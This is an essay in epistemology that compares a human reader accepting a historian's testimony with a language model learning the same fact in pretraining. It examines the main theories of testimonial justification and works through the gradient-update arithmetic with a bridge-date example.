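# How language model pretraining differs from a human reader accepting testimony

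## What is being compared: a reader who is told something and a model in pretraining

In philosophy, testimony is someone's saying or writing that something is so, considered as a source of belief for others. Suppose a historian writes in a book about a small town, "The bridge at Velm was opened in 1931", and a woman who reads it comes to believe that the bridge opened in 1931. She did not see the opening and has never looked at the town's records, so if her belief is reasonable, that is at least partly because the historian wrote the sentence. A company also includes the book in the huge collection of text on which it trains a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When someone later asks the model when the bridge at Velm opened, it produces the answer 1931.

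People naturally say that a reader and a model both know something because a historian said it, and this description has some merit. An Alignment Forum post, *How do LLMs give truthful answers*, tentatively suggests that a model which answers at once, without writing out any reasoning, has usually not weighed the evidence for its answer, but gives it because human texts such as Wikipedia gave it and training put extra weight on those texts. Much of what people believe has a similar history. A Sheffield doctoral thesis, *The Nature of Testimonial Justification* (2014), quotes the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who points out that beliefs about the distant past rest on the writings of historians, and beliefs about the microworld on the word of physicists. If a person can know the date of a bridge from a historian's word, it is fair to ask why a model could not.

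The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes the basic human case as one in which someone tells us something, we accept it, and we thereby form a belief based on testimony. The woman's case clearly includes a person who tells, a person who accepts, and a resulting belief, but each of these is open to doubt in the model's case.

Writing can be testimony, so the doubt does not come from the words being on a page. In an example from *The Nature of Testimonial Justification*, an astronomer notes in her diary that the sky was too cloudy to see anything on January 25th, and months later a colleague finds the diary and believes it. The thesis counts the entry as testimony even though the astronomer wrote it only for herself. C. A. J. Coady's 1992 definition is stricter. It requires the speaker to offer the statement as evidence, to have the competence to make it,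 and to direct it to people who need evidence on the matter. Elizabeth Fricker's definition does not restrict the subject matter or the speaker's relation to the facts. The broad definition is the better starting point for a comparison with language models, since a narrow one could settle the matter by stipulation.

### What theories of testimony ask of speaker and hearer

Testimonial justification is whatever makes it epistemically proper to believe something because a source said it. "Epistemically proper" means proper for the purpose of getting at the truth, rather than being polite or keeping the peace. A belief can be true but unjustified, as when the woman guesses the year correctly. She can also lose justification she had. If she finds 1934 carved into the bridge's parapet, she has a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have.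 Nearly everyone in the debate accepts this much, but they disagree about what gives her the justification in the first place.

Global reductionism treats her belief as the conclusion of an argument: the book says that the bridge opened in 1931, and what people report is mostly true, so the bridge probably opened in 1931. All reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons for trust that don't themselves rest on testimony. On the global version, these reasons have to support testimony in general. David Hume, usually cited as the view's forerunner, thought that our confidence in witnesses comes from "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". The woman gets the second premise from a lifetime of episodes like being told that a shop shuts at six, arriving at half past and finding it shut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems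 of Testimony* sets out the standard objections. She would have to check the historian against another historian, and that one against a third, in a regress or a circle. She has also confirmed for herself only a small fraction of what people have told her. And testimony may be too mixed a category to have a useful overall track record, since your friends are good witnesses about their own taste in music and perhaps poor ones about politics.

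Local reductionists say the woman needs reason to think that this historian is reliable about this sort of thing on this occasion, not that testimony as a whole is reliable. Perhaps she has compared his dates for three churches with the foundation stones and found them right. This avoids the regress, because she checked the stones herself, but it may require more evidence than people have. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel knows almost nothing about him, and most of us think she may believe him. Tim Kenyon replies that the setting gives a hearer information even when she doesn't know the speaker. Small children have had no chance to test their parents either. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Fricker, hold a hybrid view in which adults need positive reasons and young children do not. In either version of reductionism, the historian's care doesn't help the woman unless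 she has reasons of her own for relying on him.

Anti-reductionists, by contrast, hold that a hearer may believe what she is told by default. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), says that if a speaker asserts something to a hearer, then under normal conditions it is correct for the hearer to accept it, unless she has special reasons to object. "Accept" here means accept as true, and the result is full belief. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and opponent, argued that if trust came from experience it would grow with experience, but in fact it is "strongest in childhood, and limited and restrained by experience". Critics object that the default permits gullibility. It seems to cover believing an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website or, in Jennifer Lackey's example, a notebook, apparently in English, that aliens drop on your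 way home. In response, some anti-reductionists also require the hearer to be sensitive to warning signs, whether or not she consciously looks for them. Philosophers call this "monitoring".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates anti-reductionism by comparing testimony to the input to a machine. A telling goes into the hearer's testimony-processing faculty and a belief comes out. That sounds much more like training a language model than Hume's argument does, but the comparison still depends on human traits. The faculty Reid had in mind produces belief, belongs to creatures naturally inclined to tell one another the truth, and comes with some sense of when not to trust a speaker.

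Reliabilists think the woman does not need reasons. They hold that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can defend it. Testimony involves at least two processes, the one that led the speaker to make the claim and the one that led the hearer to accept it. Sanford Goldberg uses a pair of cases to show that the speaker's process matters, and they apply easily to Velm. Suppose the historian took the date from the council minutes in one case, while in the other he acted out of character, made it up for effect and happened to get the year right. The woman reads the same page with the same care both times, yet it seems that she knows the date only in the first case. If so, reliabilists should take into account processes outside her mind, and many do.

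Reliabilists have difficulty saying which processes count toward justification. David Barnett's objection imagines two informants, one reliable and one not, who seem exactly alike to the hearer. A reliabilist who counts the speaker's process has to say that she is justified in believing the reliable informant but not the unreliable one, even though she cannot tell them apart. This seems wrong to many philosophers. Internalists, who hold that justification depends on the reasons a believer can bring to bear, think it shows that reliabilism leaves out the main thing. The same disagreement arises about machines. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist criteria for knowledge but fail internalist ones, and it sides with the internalists about human knowledge.

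On the assurance view, a friend who tells you that the ice cream shop is open gives you more than evidence about the shop. He vouches to you that it is open, and this gives you a special reason to believe him. On Edward Hinchman's account, telling requires the speaker to intend the hearer to gain a reason for belief, and the hearer to gain it by recognising that intention. Defenders of the view argue that such a reason is not evidence, because a fingerprint is evidence that someone was in the shop whatever they intended, but nobody can give an assurance by accident. This is the most demanding theory of what passes between speaker and hearer, since the speaker must offer something and the hearer must recognise the offer. It fits a printed history less well than a conversation, because the historian never knew who would read the book.

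The claim that a model "inherits" knowledge seems to rely on a separate idea, the inheritance or transmission view of testimony. On this view, the hearer's belief rests on the speaker's own justification. If the historian read the council minutes, then the minutes support the woman's belief too, although she has never seen them. *The Nature of Testimonial Justification* defends a version of this view for at least some testimony, and contrasts it with the view that we use speakers as we use thermometers or tree rings, as evidence from which we draw our own conclusions. Nick Leonard argues against the inheritance view with a case in which two detectives each tell you that there was exactly one thief, one because he has excellent evidence against Steph and the other because she has excellent evidence against Seth. You seem well justified in believing that there was one thief. But if you had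 literally inherited both bodies of evidence, your evidence would point to two different people.

### What happens in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Software splits all the text into tokens before training begins. The Velm sentence might become about ten tokens, with "Velm" split in two because the name is rare. For simplicity, we treat "1931" as a single token.

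The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, of which large models have billions or more. Its input is a stretch of tokens, and its output is the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Before training, these probabilities are close to arbitrary. Partway through, after the model has been trained on a lot of text about other bridges, much of the probability after "The bridge at Velm was opened in" will be on years, but not especially on the right one. Suppose "1931" gets 1%.

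The next token in the book is "1931", and the training software scores the prediction against it. This score, called the loss, is high when the model gave the actual token a low probability. The usual formula is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 1% gives a loss of about 4.6, 50% gives about 0.7, and 100% would give 0. The software calculates a loss at every position in the sentence, including "bridge" and "opened". It then works out how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger or smaller, and moves all of the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. This small change, called a gradient update, makes the text just processed more probable.

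In practice, the software averages the loss over a batch, often millions of tokens from unrelated texts, and makes one update for the whole batch rather than a separate one for the Velm sentence. The page from the local history may share its update with recipes, court judgments, computer code and a novel. The model keeps no separate copy of the page, only the page's contribution to the change in the parameters. An exposure is one occasion in training when a given text or fact is processed. The Velm date might have one exposure or thousands, depending on how many books and web pages repeat it and how often the developers run through the same material.

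*Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) gives the training objective as maximising the probability of the text, which makes no reference to truth, and describes pretraining as the main phase in which a model acquires knowledge. Both statements can be right, because a good way to make "1931" probable after those words is to encode some connection between the bridge and the year in the parameters. If the connection is robust enough, it will also affect the model's answer when a user asks about the bridge in words that appear nowhere in the book. According to *LMEnt* (2025), how such connections form is underexplored, partly because it is hard to find every place in a training collection where a given fact occurs. The project therefore supplies a collection with every mention of a person, place or thing labelled, and a set of models trained on it.

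### The claim under test

Suppose a model has a belief-like state that the bridge at Velm opened in 1931 because it was pretrained on texts that said so. The claim to be tested is that testimony can justify this state, as it can justify the reader's belief.

The word "can" matters because not everything the woman reads gives her a justified belief, and nobody should ask more of the model. The claim also concerns only one kind of justification. If it fails, the model's state might still be justified in another way, just as a weather forecaster's belief about tomorrow may be well founded though nobody told her what the weather would be. Establishing the claim also takes more than showing a causal chain from historian to output. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, says that text-trained models inherit patterns of testimony and of earlier correction. If an early edition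 gave 1930 and a reader's letter led to a correction, the effect of that letter may survive in the parameters. But Reynolds rightly distinguishes this causal influence from warrant, since a misprint also has causal influence.

A belief-like state is a stable state of a model that guides its answers and inferences as a belief would, whether or not the model is conscious. Producing "1931" once, after the exact words of the book, is not enough to show that a model has one. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and then give Hamburg when the wording changes. In the Velm case, we would want the model to give the same year under different phrasings, answer "no" when asked whether the bridge was open in 1925, and correctly say how old it was in 1981.

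How much coherence belief requires is debatable. On the strictest standard that Fierro and colleagues formalise, a believer also believes everything that follows from the belief and nothing that conflicts with it. They ran a small test of this standard on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which failed because its answers were that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses lay eggs. Many people would give the same three answers, which suggests that the standard is too strict for ordinary belief. The model passed on a looser standard, which requires only probable consistency among relevant propositions.

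The question is therefore whether testimony can justify a model's belief-like states, if it has any. Philosophers disagree about whether models know anything. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of whom described themselves as philosophers and a little over a third as computer scientists. When asked whether large language models know things now, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. More respondents in both groups thought such models could know things in theory. On that question, 24% of the philosophers said yes and 33% said no, while 55% of the computer scientists said yes and 21% said no. The rest were undecided or found the question unclear.

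These figures record what about fifty philosophers and a smaller number of computer scientists thought in 2024 about the models of that time. They are not evidence about what models are like. Some of the disagreement is about what knowledge is. Among the philosophers, 62% favoured a definition on which knowledge comes from acts of intellectual virtue, meaning roughly that the knower reaches the truth because she was aiming at it, and 47% favoured justified true belief. Only 22% of the philosophers denied that non-human entities can know.

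Philosophers have written much more about a related question, whether a user may treat what a chatbot tells her as testimony. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) surveys the literature on whether chatbots make assertions. Many authors say that they do. Others will reject the idea because, like Bernard Williams, they tie assertion to deciding to say something that does or does not reflect what one believes. Freiman (2024) proposes a separate category of "AI-testimony" with three conditions: the content is propositional, no other human is directly involved in generating and delivering it, and the output seems human-like to the recipient.

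All of that concerns the link from model to user. The claim about Velm concerns the earlier link, from historian to model, and an answer about one link doesn't settle the other. A user might reasonably rely on the model as she relies on a thermometer, which doesn't imply that anyone gave the model justification for anything. A model might also have justified belief-like states but be unable to vouch for them to anyone. Freiman's conditions don't cover how the machine got its content, so a model could satisfy all three whatever the answer to the question about pretraining.

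The claim has to survive four differences between the woman with her book and the model in training:

- The woman accepts the sentence, taking it as true and as a premise for further thought, whereas a gradient update makes a string of tokens more probable.
- She may notice, even without trying to, that the historian is careless or has an axe to grind, whereas the training procedure has no step at which anything checks the sentence before the update.
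- She probably reads the sentence once, whereas training may expose the model to it once or many times, in copies and in other people's rewordings.
- The historian wrote for readers like her, whereas nobody was addressing the model.

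## How to test whether a difference matters

A model in pretraining differs from a woman reading a local history in far more than four ways, so we need some way to tell which differences matter. The woman has eyes, had a childhood and paid for the book, but nobody would argue that testimony cannot justify a model's belief-like state because of any of these differences. People do argue this from the fact that nobody addresses the model, or that it never accepts anything.

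Counting differences isn't enough, because some differences are harmless and some similarities are worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) quotes David Hume, who thought instead that any departure from similarity weakens an argument from one case to another in proportion. Peter Achinstein gives an example of a worthless similarity. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but this gives us no reason to expect congruent lines to do so.

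The philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided an analogy into three parts, using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, the negative analogy of the known differences, and the neutral analogy of whatever we have not yet established either way and can still investigate. In an example from Religion Online's *Models in Science*, physicists who model a gas as tiny billiard balls give its particles mass and velocity (positive) but not colour (negative). Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked well for hydrogen, but its neutral analogies turned out to be negative for atoms with more than one electron, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

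In the Velm case, the historian's sentence helps to cause the answer "1931" in both the woman and the model, which is part of the positive analogy. The four differences belong to the negative analogy. Testimonial justification belongs to the neutral analogy, because the woman has it and we don't know whether the model does.

Hesse allowed an inference about the neutral part only if the shared properties are causally related to the property of interest in the familiar case, and the two cases have no known essential difference. She thought, for example, that physicists had to give up comparing heat to a flowing fluid once they discovered that heat is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly objects that what is essential depends on what you are trying to infer. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. This makes it reasonable to guess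 that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with the same surface area, even though a box has a dimension that a rectangle lacks.

### The model as speaker and as hearer

Bell's Virginia Tech master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), applies Hesse's conditions to AI systems that act as testifiers. Most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate, which Bell presumes current systems lack. He recommends keeping these definitions and treating a system as if it were a human testifier unless it obviously differs from one in ways that bear on the question.

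Suppose two chatbots disagree about a medical question and you cannot judge the medicine yourself. If they were doctors, you would look at their track records, what other doctors think and whether either has a stake in the answer. These are evidence of which doctor is likely to be right, and that evidence doesn't depend on the doctors' intentions to communicate. Bell therefore thinks much the same advice applies to the chatbots.

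To get this result, he amends Hesse's conditions in two ways that are also useful for the Velm case. First, the shared properties can ground the property of interest instead of causing it. For example, a good track record is part of what it is for a doctor to deserve trust, not a cause of it. Second, he replaces "no essential difference" with the narrower test that there is no known difference that would break the link between the shared properties and the property of interest.

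Bell considers AI systems only as speakers, though, and two of Bell's points apply differently to hearers. When a user relies on a chatbot, the belief and its justification belong to the user, so assuming that the chatbot has no mental states has little effect on Bell's argument. But a hearer without mental states has no belief to justify, which is why the claim about Velm is conditional on the model having a belief-like state. Bell also lists training data among the properties of AI systems that have no human counterpart. That is reasonable for a speaker, but a hearer's training data correspond to everything the woman has ever read.

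Bell warns that his method is probably the wrong one when a question depends on a system's internal constitution. Whether a system accepts what it reads or monitors it for signs of error is such a question, so we can't presume, as he can, that the differences are harmless. We also can't presume that they rule out justification. Reynolds denies that a text-trained model is a normal hearer, because it inherits the artifacts of testimonial practice without having any standing in that practice. That may be true, but a two-year-old is not a normal hearer either, and we would still need to know which abnormality deprives the model of justification, if any does.

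### The procedure

There are five steps to go through for each difference.

1. **Compare like with like.** One gradient update corresponds to one reading of a sentence, and the whole of training corresponds to a lifetime of reading. It is easy to slip from one to the other. Someone who says that the woman brings forty years of experience to the page, while an update is only a bit of arithmetic, has set her whole history against a single moment of the model's. By the time training reaches the Velm page, thousands of other books may already have shaped the parameters.

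2. **Check that human readers really have the feature.** We should look at readers as they are when we ordinarily credit them with justified beliefs, which is not always when they are at their most careful. People sometimes object that a model cannot say where it learned a fact. But most of us cannot say where we learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia. As Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, explains, we usually judge the source of a memory automatically, going by how vivid it is and how easily it comes back.

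3. **Ask which theory of testimonial justification requires the feature.** A philosopher may mention a feature only because every hearer she had in mind possessed it, so we have to ask what it does in the theory. Reductionists require the woman to have reasons for trust, because otherwise she would be trusting blindly. A childhood spent among other people is how she came by her reasons, but reductionism does not require the childhood itself.

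4. **Remove the feature from a human case, hold the rest fixed, and ask whether justification goes.** Bell does something similar when he suggests that, to think about a medical chatbot with a flat manner, we imagine a nurse without the usual emotional responses. The difficulty is in holding the rest fixed. Sanford Goldberg's pair of cases does this well, because only the historian's way of arriving at the date changes.

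5. **Ask whether another part of the system supplies it.** The woman may not check dates because the publisher paid someone else to. Whether this helps depends on the theory. The fact-checker makes her belief more likely to be true, which is what a reliabilist cares about, but he gives her no reason for trust if she has no idea that he exists. The help also has to reach the belief in question. Reynolds holds that the history of human correction supports what a model produces only when the correction survives the selection of texts and the training.

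### An easy case

Nobody should worry about the difference in reading speed, and the procedure should give that result. If one update uses a batch of four million tokens, or about three million words, the woman would need about 200 hours to read it at 250 words a minute. For a fair comparison, we should set aside batch size and consider only the sentence about the bridge, which takes her two or three seconds to read and takes the model a tiny fraction of that to process.

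Humans read slowly, some much more slowly than others, but none of the main theories of testimony requires slowness. If a reader took in just as much of a page in half the time, she would be just as justified in believing it. She would lose nothing that another part of the system would have to supply, so the difference in speed is superficial.

A difference can look important only because, in people, it usually accompanies something else that is. For example, people who read very fast tend to misread, or to not consider whether the author is reliable. Those failures do the damage, rather than the speed itself, so we should test each of them separately.

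### Unjustified, or justified in some other way

A difference that matters may leave the belief unjustified, or justified by something other than testimony. For example, someone who believes that the bridge at Velm opened in 1931 because the number came to her in a dream has no justification for her belief. But if a man whispers hoarsely that he has lost his voice, you have good reason to believe him. Your reason is the sound of his voice rather than his testimony, since you would have had the same reason if he had hoarsely recited the alphabet.

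The claim under test fails whether the missing feature leaves the model's state unjustified or the state is justified in another way, but the consequences are very different. In the first case, even the model's correct answers are badly founded. In the second, the state may be as well founded as a belief we form by looking at a thermometer, and the only mistake was to call it testimonial. An argument that nobody tells the model anything could at most show that its justification isn't testimonial. To conclude that its states have no good basis, one must also rule out other kinds of justification.

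This distinction is sharp on the assurance view, which holds that a speaker's assurance is not evidence. It is much less sharp on reductionism, where a hearer who believes a speaker is already reasoning from evidence about what people say. If a model's state is based on regularities in what thousands of people have written, a reductionist could call its justification testimonial or inductive, and the choice may matter little.

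### Is reliability enough?

If reliability is enough for justification, a model whose training tends to produce true states could be justified even if it had no reasons for them and no inkling of where they came from. Keith Lehrer's case of Mr Truetemp, from his 1990 book *Theory of Knowledge*, is meant to show that reliability isn't enough. *On Mr Truetemp’s Lack of Virtue* quotes the case in full. A surgeon implants a small device in a man's head without his knowledge. The device measures the temperature very accurately and makes him think of the correct figure. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer and accepts the thoughts unreflectively. He now thinks it is 104 degrees, and he is right. Lehrer says the man surely doesn't know this, because he has no idea whether his thoughts about the temperature are reliable.

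The Truetemp case is attractive as a stand-in for a language model because in both, someone else has installed a process that yields correct answers, and whatever gives the answers has no access to why they are correct. Alvin Goldman, the leading reliabilist, shared the intuition that Truetemp lacks knowledge but thought it misleading. According to Nagel, he held that we judge beliefs by comparing them with familiar examples of good and bad thinking, and that Truetemp's device resembles none of the good ones. Nagel finds this explanation incomplete. If the device merely fails to match anything familiar, we might expect to have no clear reaction, but many people have a firmly negative one.

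Nagel explains that Truetemp's belief forms in two stages: the device puts a thought into his head, and then he accepts it. People who stop to consider an odd thought are reliable only if they have something relevant to go on, and Truetemp has nothing. So on the most natural reading, his way of forming beliefs isn't reliable, and he is not a counterexample to reliabilism. A defender of Lehrer can answer that the device also makes him accept the thoughts, and only those thoughts, so the whole process can't go wrong. Nagel allows that we can, with some effort, read the case this way, but she doubts that our intuitions about such an unselfconscious process deserve much weight. Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties*, similarly argues that Lehrer's description leaves out too much and leads readers to make mistaken assumptions about Truetemp's situation.

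*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* instead accepts Lehrer's verdict and explains it by what Truetemp fails to do. He has not acquired a skill through practice, as an archer does, and he is neither curious nor conscientious about his strange thoughts. It's unclear how this would apply to a model, since pretraining involves an enormous amount of practice, but at predicting text.

Truetemp isn't a good test of what happens when we remove one feature and hold the rest fixed, because Lehrer takes away the man's reasons for trusting his thoughts but also adds a puzzle that the man notices and ignores. Suppose the man has had the device since birth, and his thoughts about temperature have never seemed any odder to him than his thoughts about colour. It is then much less obvious that he doesn't know how hot it is. A model in pretraining isn't puzzled by its own states either, so a negative verdict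 on Lehrer's original case doesn't directly apply to it. Lehrer's verdict is also about knowledge, so one could agree that the man doesn't know the temperature and still think his belief is justified.

No one tells Truetemp anything either, so if his belief is justified, it is justified without testimony. Now suppose the surgeon fills the device with dates from careful local histories, and Truetemp finds himself thinking that the bridge at Velm opened in 1931. He is right because a historian wrote it down. A simple reliabilist would call his belief justified, but it is harder to say whether it is justified by testimony. Someone who thinks that testimony passes on the speaker's own justification might say it is, because the chain leads back to the historian's research. A defender of the assurance view would disagree, because Truetemp has never understood any sentence as another person's word.

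### Verdicts that depend on a theory

One possible objection is that this procedure can't settle whether a difference matters. A difference may matter on one theory of testimony but not on another, and philosophers have disagreed about testimony at least since Hume and Reid.

Some verdicts about whether a difference matters don't depend on which theory of testimony is right. Reading speed doesn't matter on any existing theory, so it is superficial unless someone proposes a new theory on which it matters. Likewise, a difference that mattered on every theory would matter whichever one was true. If a difference matters on only one theory, defenders of that theory must say that the model's state lacks testimonial justification, and that the same is true of any person who is like the model in the relevant respect. If such a person still seems to have learned something from what she read, that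 is a reason to doubt the theory, whatever we think about language models.

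## Whether a gradient update can count as acceptance

A reader can accept a historian's sentence, whereas a gradient update makes a string of tokens more probable. This difference may not be decisive, because philosophers use "acceptance" for several things, and at least one of them happens to people without their deciding anything. Which of these an update could amount to depends on what exactly an update does.

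### One update, step by step

Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If $z_k$ is the score of token $k$, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

so a token with a higher score gets a higher probability. If $y$ is the token that actually comes next, the loss (in full, the cross-entropy loss) is

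$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

*Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) derives the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each score rises. Raising the actual token's score lowers the first term one for one. Raising any token's score, including the actual token's, raises the second term at a rate equal to that token's probability. The gradient is therefore $p_y - 1$ for the actual token and $p_k$ for every other token. Training moves each score opposite to its gradient, so the actual token's score rises and all the others fall.

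Suppose that, partway through training, the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.10 after "The bridge at Velm was opened in". It gives "1913" a probability of 0.60, perhaps because a better-known bridge nearby opened that year. We treat all other tokens as a single third option with the remaining 0.30. The next token in the text is "1931", and we take one gradient step of size 1 directly on the scores.

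| Next token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "1931" | 0.10 | +0.90 | 0.31 |
| "1913" | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.41 |
| everything else | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.28 |

Each probability in the last column is the old probability multiplied by $e$ raised to the change in its score, then rescaled so that the three add up to 1. The loss falls from 2.30 to 1.18. If the year had been misprinted on the page as 1913, the same formula would have raised the probability of "1913" from 0.60 to 0.74. The formula includes the token on the page and the model's own probabilities, but not the year the bridge actually opened.

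Real training changes the parameters from which the model computes the scores, rather than the scores themselves. Raising the score of "1931" after these words can therefore also change the scores after other words, such as a question about the bridge's age. The steps are also far smaller, and in a batch of four million tokens the date on the Velm page contributes only one four-millionth of the average, so a single update is unlikely to produce a jump from 0.10 to 0.31.

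### What the loss rewards

Suppose the training collection has 100 texts containing the words "The bridge at Velm was opened in", and 70 of them continue with 1931 and 30 with 1913. If $p$ is the model's probability for "1931", each of the 70 raises the score of "1931" by an amount proportional to $1 - p$, and each of the 30 lowers it by an amount proportional to $p$. These changes cancel when $0.7(1 - p) = 0.3p$, which gives $p = 0.7$. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the loss in this general form, with the distribution of the whole dataset instead of a single correct token.

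If 70% of the texts give the true date, 1931, and 30% give the misprint, 1913, the average loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when the model assigns the dates probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A model that gave 0.99 to the true date and 0.01 to the misprint would have a higher average loss, about 1.39, because the objective depends on what people wrote next, whether or not it is true.

A sensible reader of the same 100 texts wouldn't usually end up 70% confident, because the strength of the evidence depends on how the texts were produced as well as how many give each year. If the writers had worked independently, one of the two years had to be right, and each writer was right 70% of the time, the 40 extra texts giving 1931 would make the odds hundreds of trillions to one in its favour. If instead the 70 had all copied one careless guidebook, and the 30 had each checked the council minutes, she ought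 to believe 1913.

Some experimental evidence suggests that models mirror disagreement in their training data. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes a companion study that trained a model from scratch on text with a controlled amount of inconsistency, and reports that the model's probabilities appeared to follow that inconsistency. The calculation above assumes that the same words precede the date in every text. In practice, the preceding words would differ across the 100 texts, and a model can give a date one probability after a careful monograph and another after a jokey blog post.

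The loss also has no unit that corresponds to a claim. The woman accepts that the bridge opened in 1931, and she would have accepted the same thing if the historian had written that traffic first crossed it that year. The update makes his exact words more probable, including "The" and "was". Training on a sentence from another book, "It is a myth that the bridge at Velm was opened in 1931", also makes "1931" more probable after the words before it, although that book's author denies the date. So an update on a sentence is not in itself acceptance of what the sentence says, though the change it leaves in the parameters could be.

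### What philosophers mean by acceptance

L. Jonathan Cohen distinguishes acceptance from belief in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*. On his account, belief is a passive disposition to feel that something is so. It comes in degrees, and we can't switch it on at will. Acceptance is a voluntary, all-or-nothing policy of taking a claim as a premise. Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. A juror who has seen a newspaper report of the defendant's earlier convictions may be unable to stop believing he is guilty, but she can still leave that belief out of her reasoning and vote on the evidence she heard in court.

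Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, ties acceptance to the situation in which someone is reasoning. An engineer who believes that a bridge opened in 1931 may still assume it is older when she sets the weight limit, because overestimating its strength would be worse than underestimating it. She isn't pretending, and she hasn't changed her mind about the date. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, adds a further attitude, holding true, which a person can have toward a statement without understanding it. Most people who say that E = mc² have something like this attitude to it.

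Anti-reductionists use "accept" differently from Cohen, for whom it means adopting a policy. Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle, a version of their default, entitles you to accept what someone presents as true if you understand it and have no stronger reasons not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, explains that accepting here means taking at face value, and that it is "a species of belief, not a practical act distinct from belief". If testimony could justify only what a hearer accepts in Cohen's sense, the claim about Velm would fail, because nobody adopts a policy when the software adjusts a parameter.

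In Graham's account, the woman first represents the sentence as a speech act in which somebody presents it as true that the bridge opened in 1931. She then takes that representation at face value and so believes that the bridge opened in 1931. Neither step needs to be deliberate, but the first involves more than registering which words follow which, and the comparison with a model is weakest there.

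### Whether anyone has to decide

Suppose the woman is waiting for a bus beside the bridge and notices a plaque that says "Opened 1931". By the time she looks away, she believes it, without having considered whether to. If someone offered her £1,000 to believe that the bridge opened in 1850, she could say that she believed it, but she couldn't make herself believe it. For beliefs like this one, Hume seems right to treat belief as a natural instinct that reasoning can neither produce nor prevent. Descartes, by contrast, treated judgement as an act of will.

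None of the main theories of testimony implies that her belief is unjustified. Reductionists require her to have good reasons for trusting plaques, which she can have without reviewing them at the bus stop. Anti-reductionists require her to have no reason for doubt, and reliabilists require beliefs formed this way to be mostly true. The assurance view is more demanding, because she has to recognise that someone is vouching for the claim. But recognising this isn't a decision either, just as you can't help recognising a promise when a friend says "I promise".

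If justification required a deliberate act of acceptance, people would be unjustified in much of what they learn from timetables, labels and each other, because they believe it without deciding to. Psychologists can study how often human belief is automatic, but the argument requires only that some automatic beliefs are justified. So if we remove the act of deciding from a human reader and change nothing else, she is still justified. The lack of such an act in a gradient update is therefore a superficial difference from human acceptance.

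A critic can grant this and still say that the woman's belief is a response to something she read, whereas an update merely happens to a model. Hofweber and colleagues argue for a version of this view. They regard finetuning a model to adopt a belief, or editing the belief in directly, as an external modification of the model rather than a rational process on its part. They also think we don't yet have a clear notion of what counts as evidence for a language model, so norms about revising beliefs in light of evidence don't yet apply to it.

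The worked example gives this objection some support. The odds of 1931 against 1913 went from 1 to 6 to about 3 to 4, so the update on the sentence multiplied them by about 4.5. Someone weighing the sentence as evidence should choose a multiplier based on how much more likely the historian was to write "1931" if the bridge opened in 1931 than if it opened in 1913. The update's multiplier depends instead on the step size and on how surprising the token was, and the historian's care or honesty doesn't affect it. If the model had started with 0.60 on 1931 and 0.10 on 1913, the same sentence would have multiplied the odds by only about 1.65.

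This shows that updating the model doesn't involve weighing evidence, but neither does the woman's glance at the plaque. It is better to compare what reading leaves behind in her with what training leaves behind in the model. On that comparison, the claim about Velm is true only if the model ends up with a belief-like state and that state rests on somebody's having said that the bridge opened in 1931.

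### Whether anything like a belief results

Hofweber and colleagues deny that pretrained models generally have beliefs. They grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, but argue that not every representation is a belief. If I'm not the head chef of a French restaurant, I make a mistake by believing that I am, but not by imagining it. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, whereas a pretrained model's internal states have the job of helping it predict text. A false picture of the world that predicted the text well would do that job perfectly. They think this applies even to a model with a detailed and mostly accurate picture of the world, because the accuracy is only a means to prediction.

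They allow that a model can acquire the aim of truth in other ways. Developers can train it further on human ratings that reward truthful answers, connect it to the world through something like perception, or pretrain it on text selected for being true. Text that merely happens to be true isn't enough, because the argument is about what the model's states are for.

If this is right, it also counts against the claim under Burge's theory. According to Graham, Burge holds that a belief-forming capacity entitles someone to a belief if it is working normally on the occasion, is reliable in normal conditions, and has the function of producing true beliefs. An entitled belief can therefore be false, as when a normally honest stranger lies to you. But the theory still requires a capacity whose function is to produce true beliefs, and Hofweber and colleagues say pretraining doesn't supply one.

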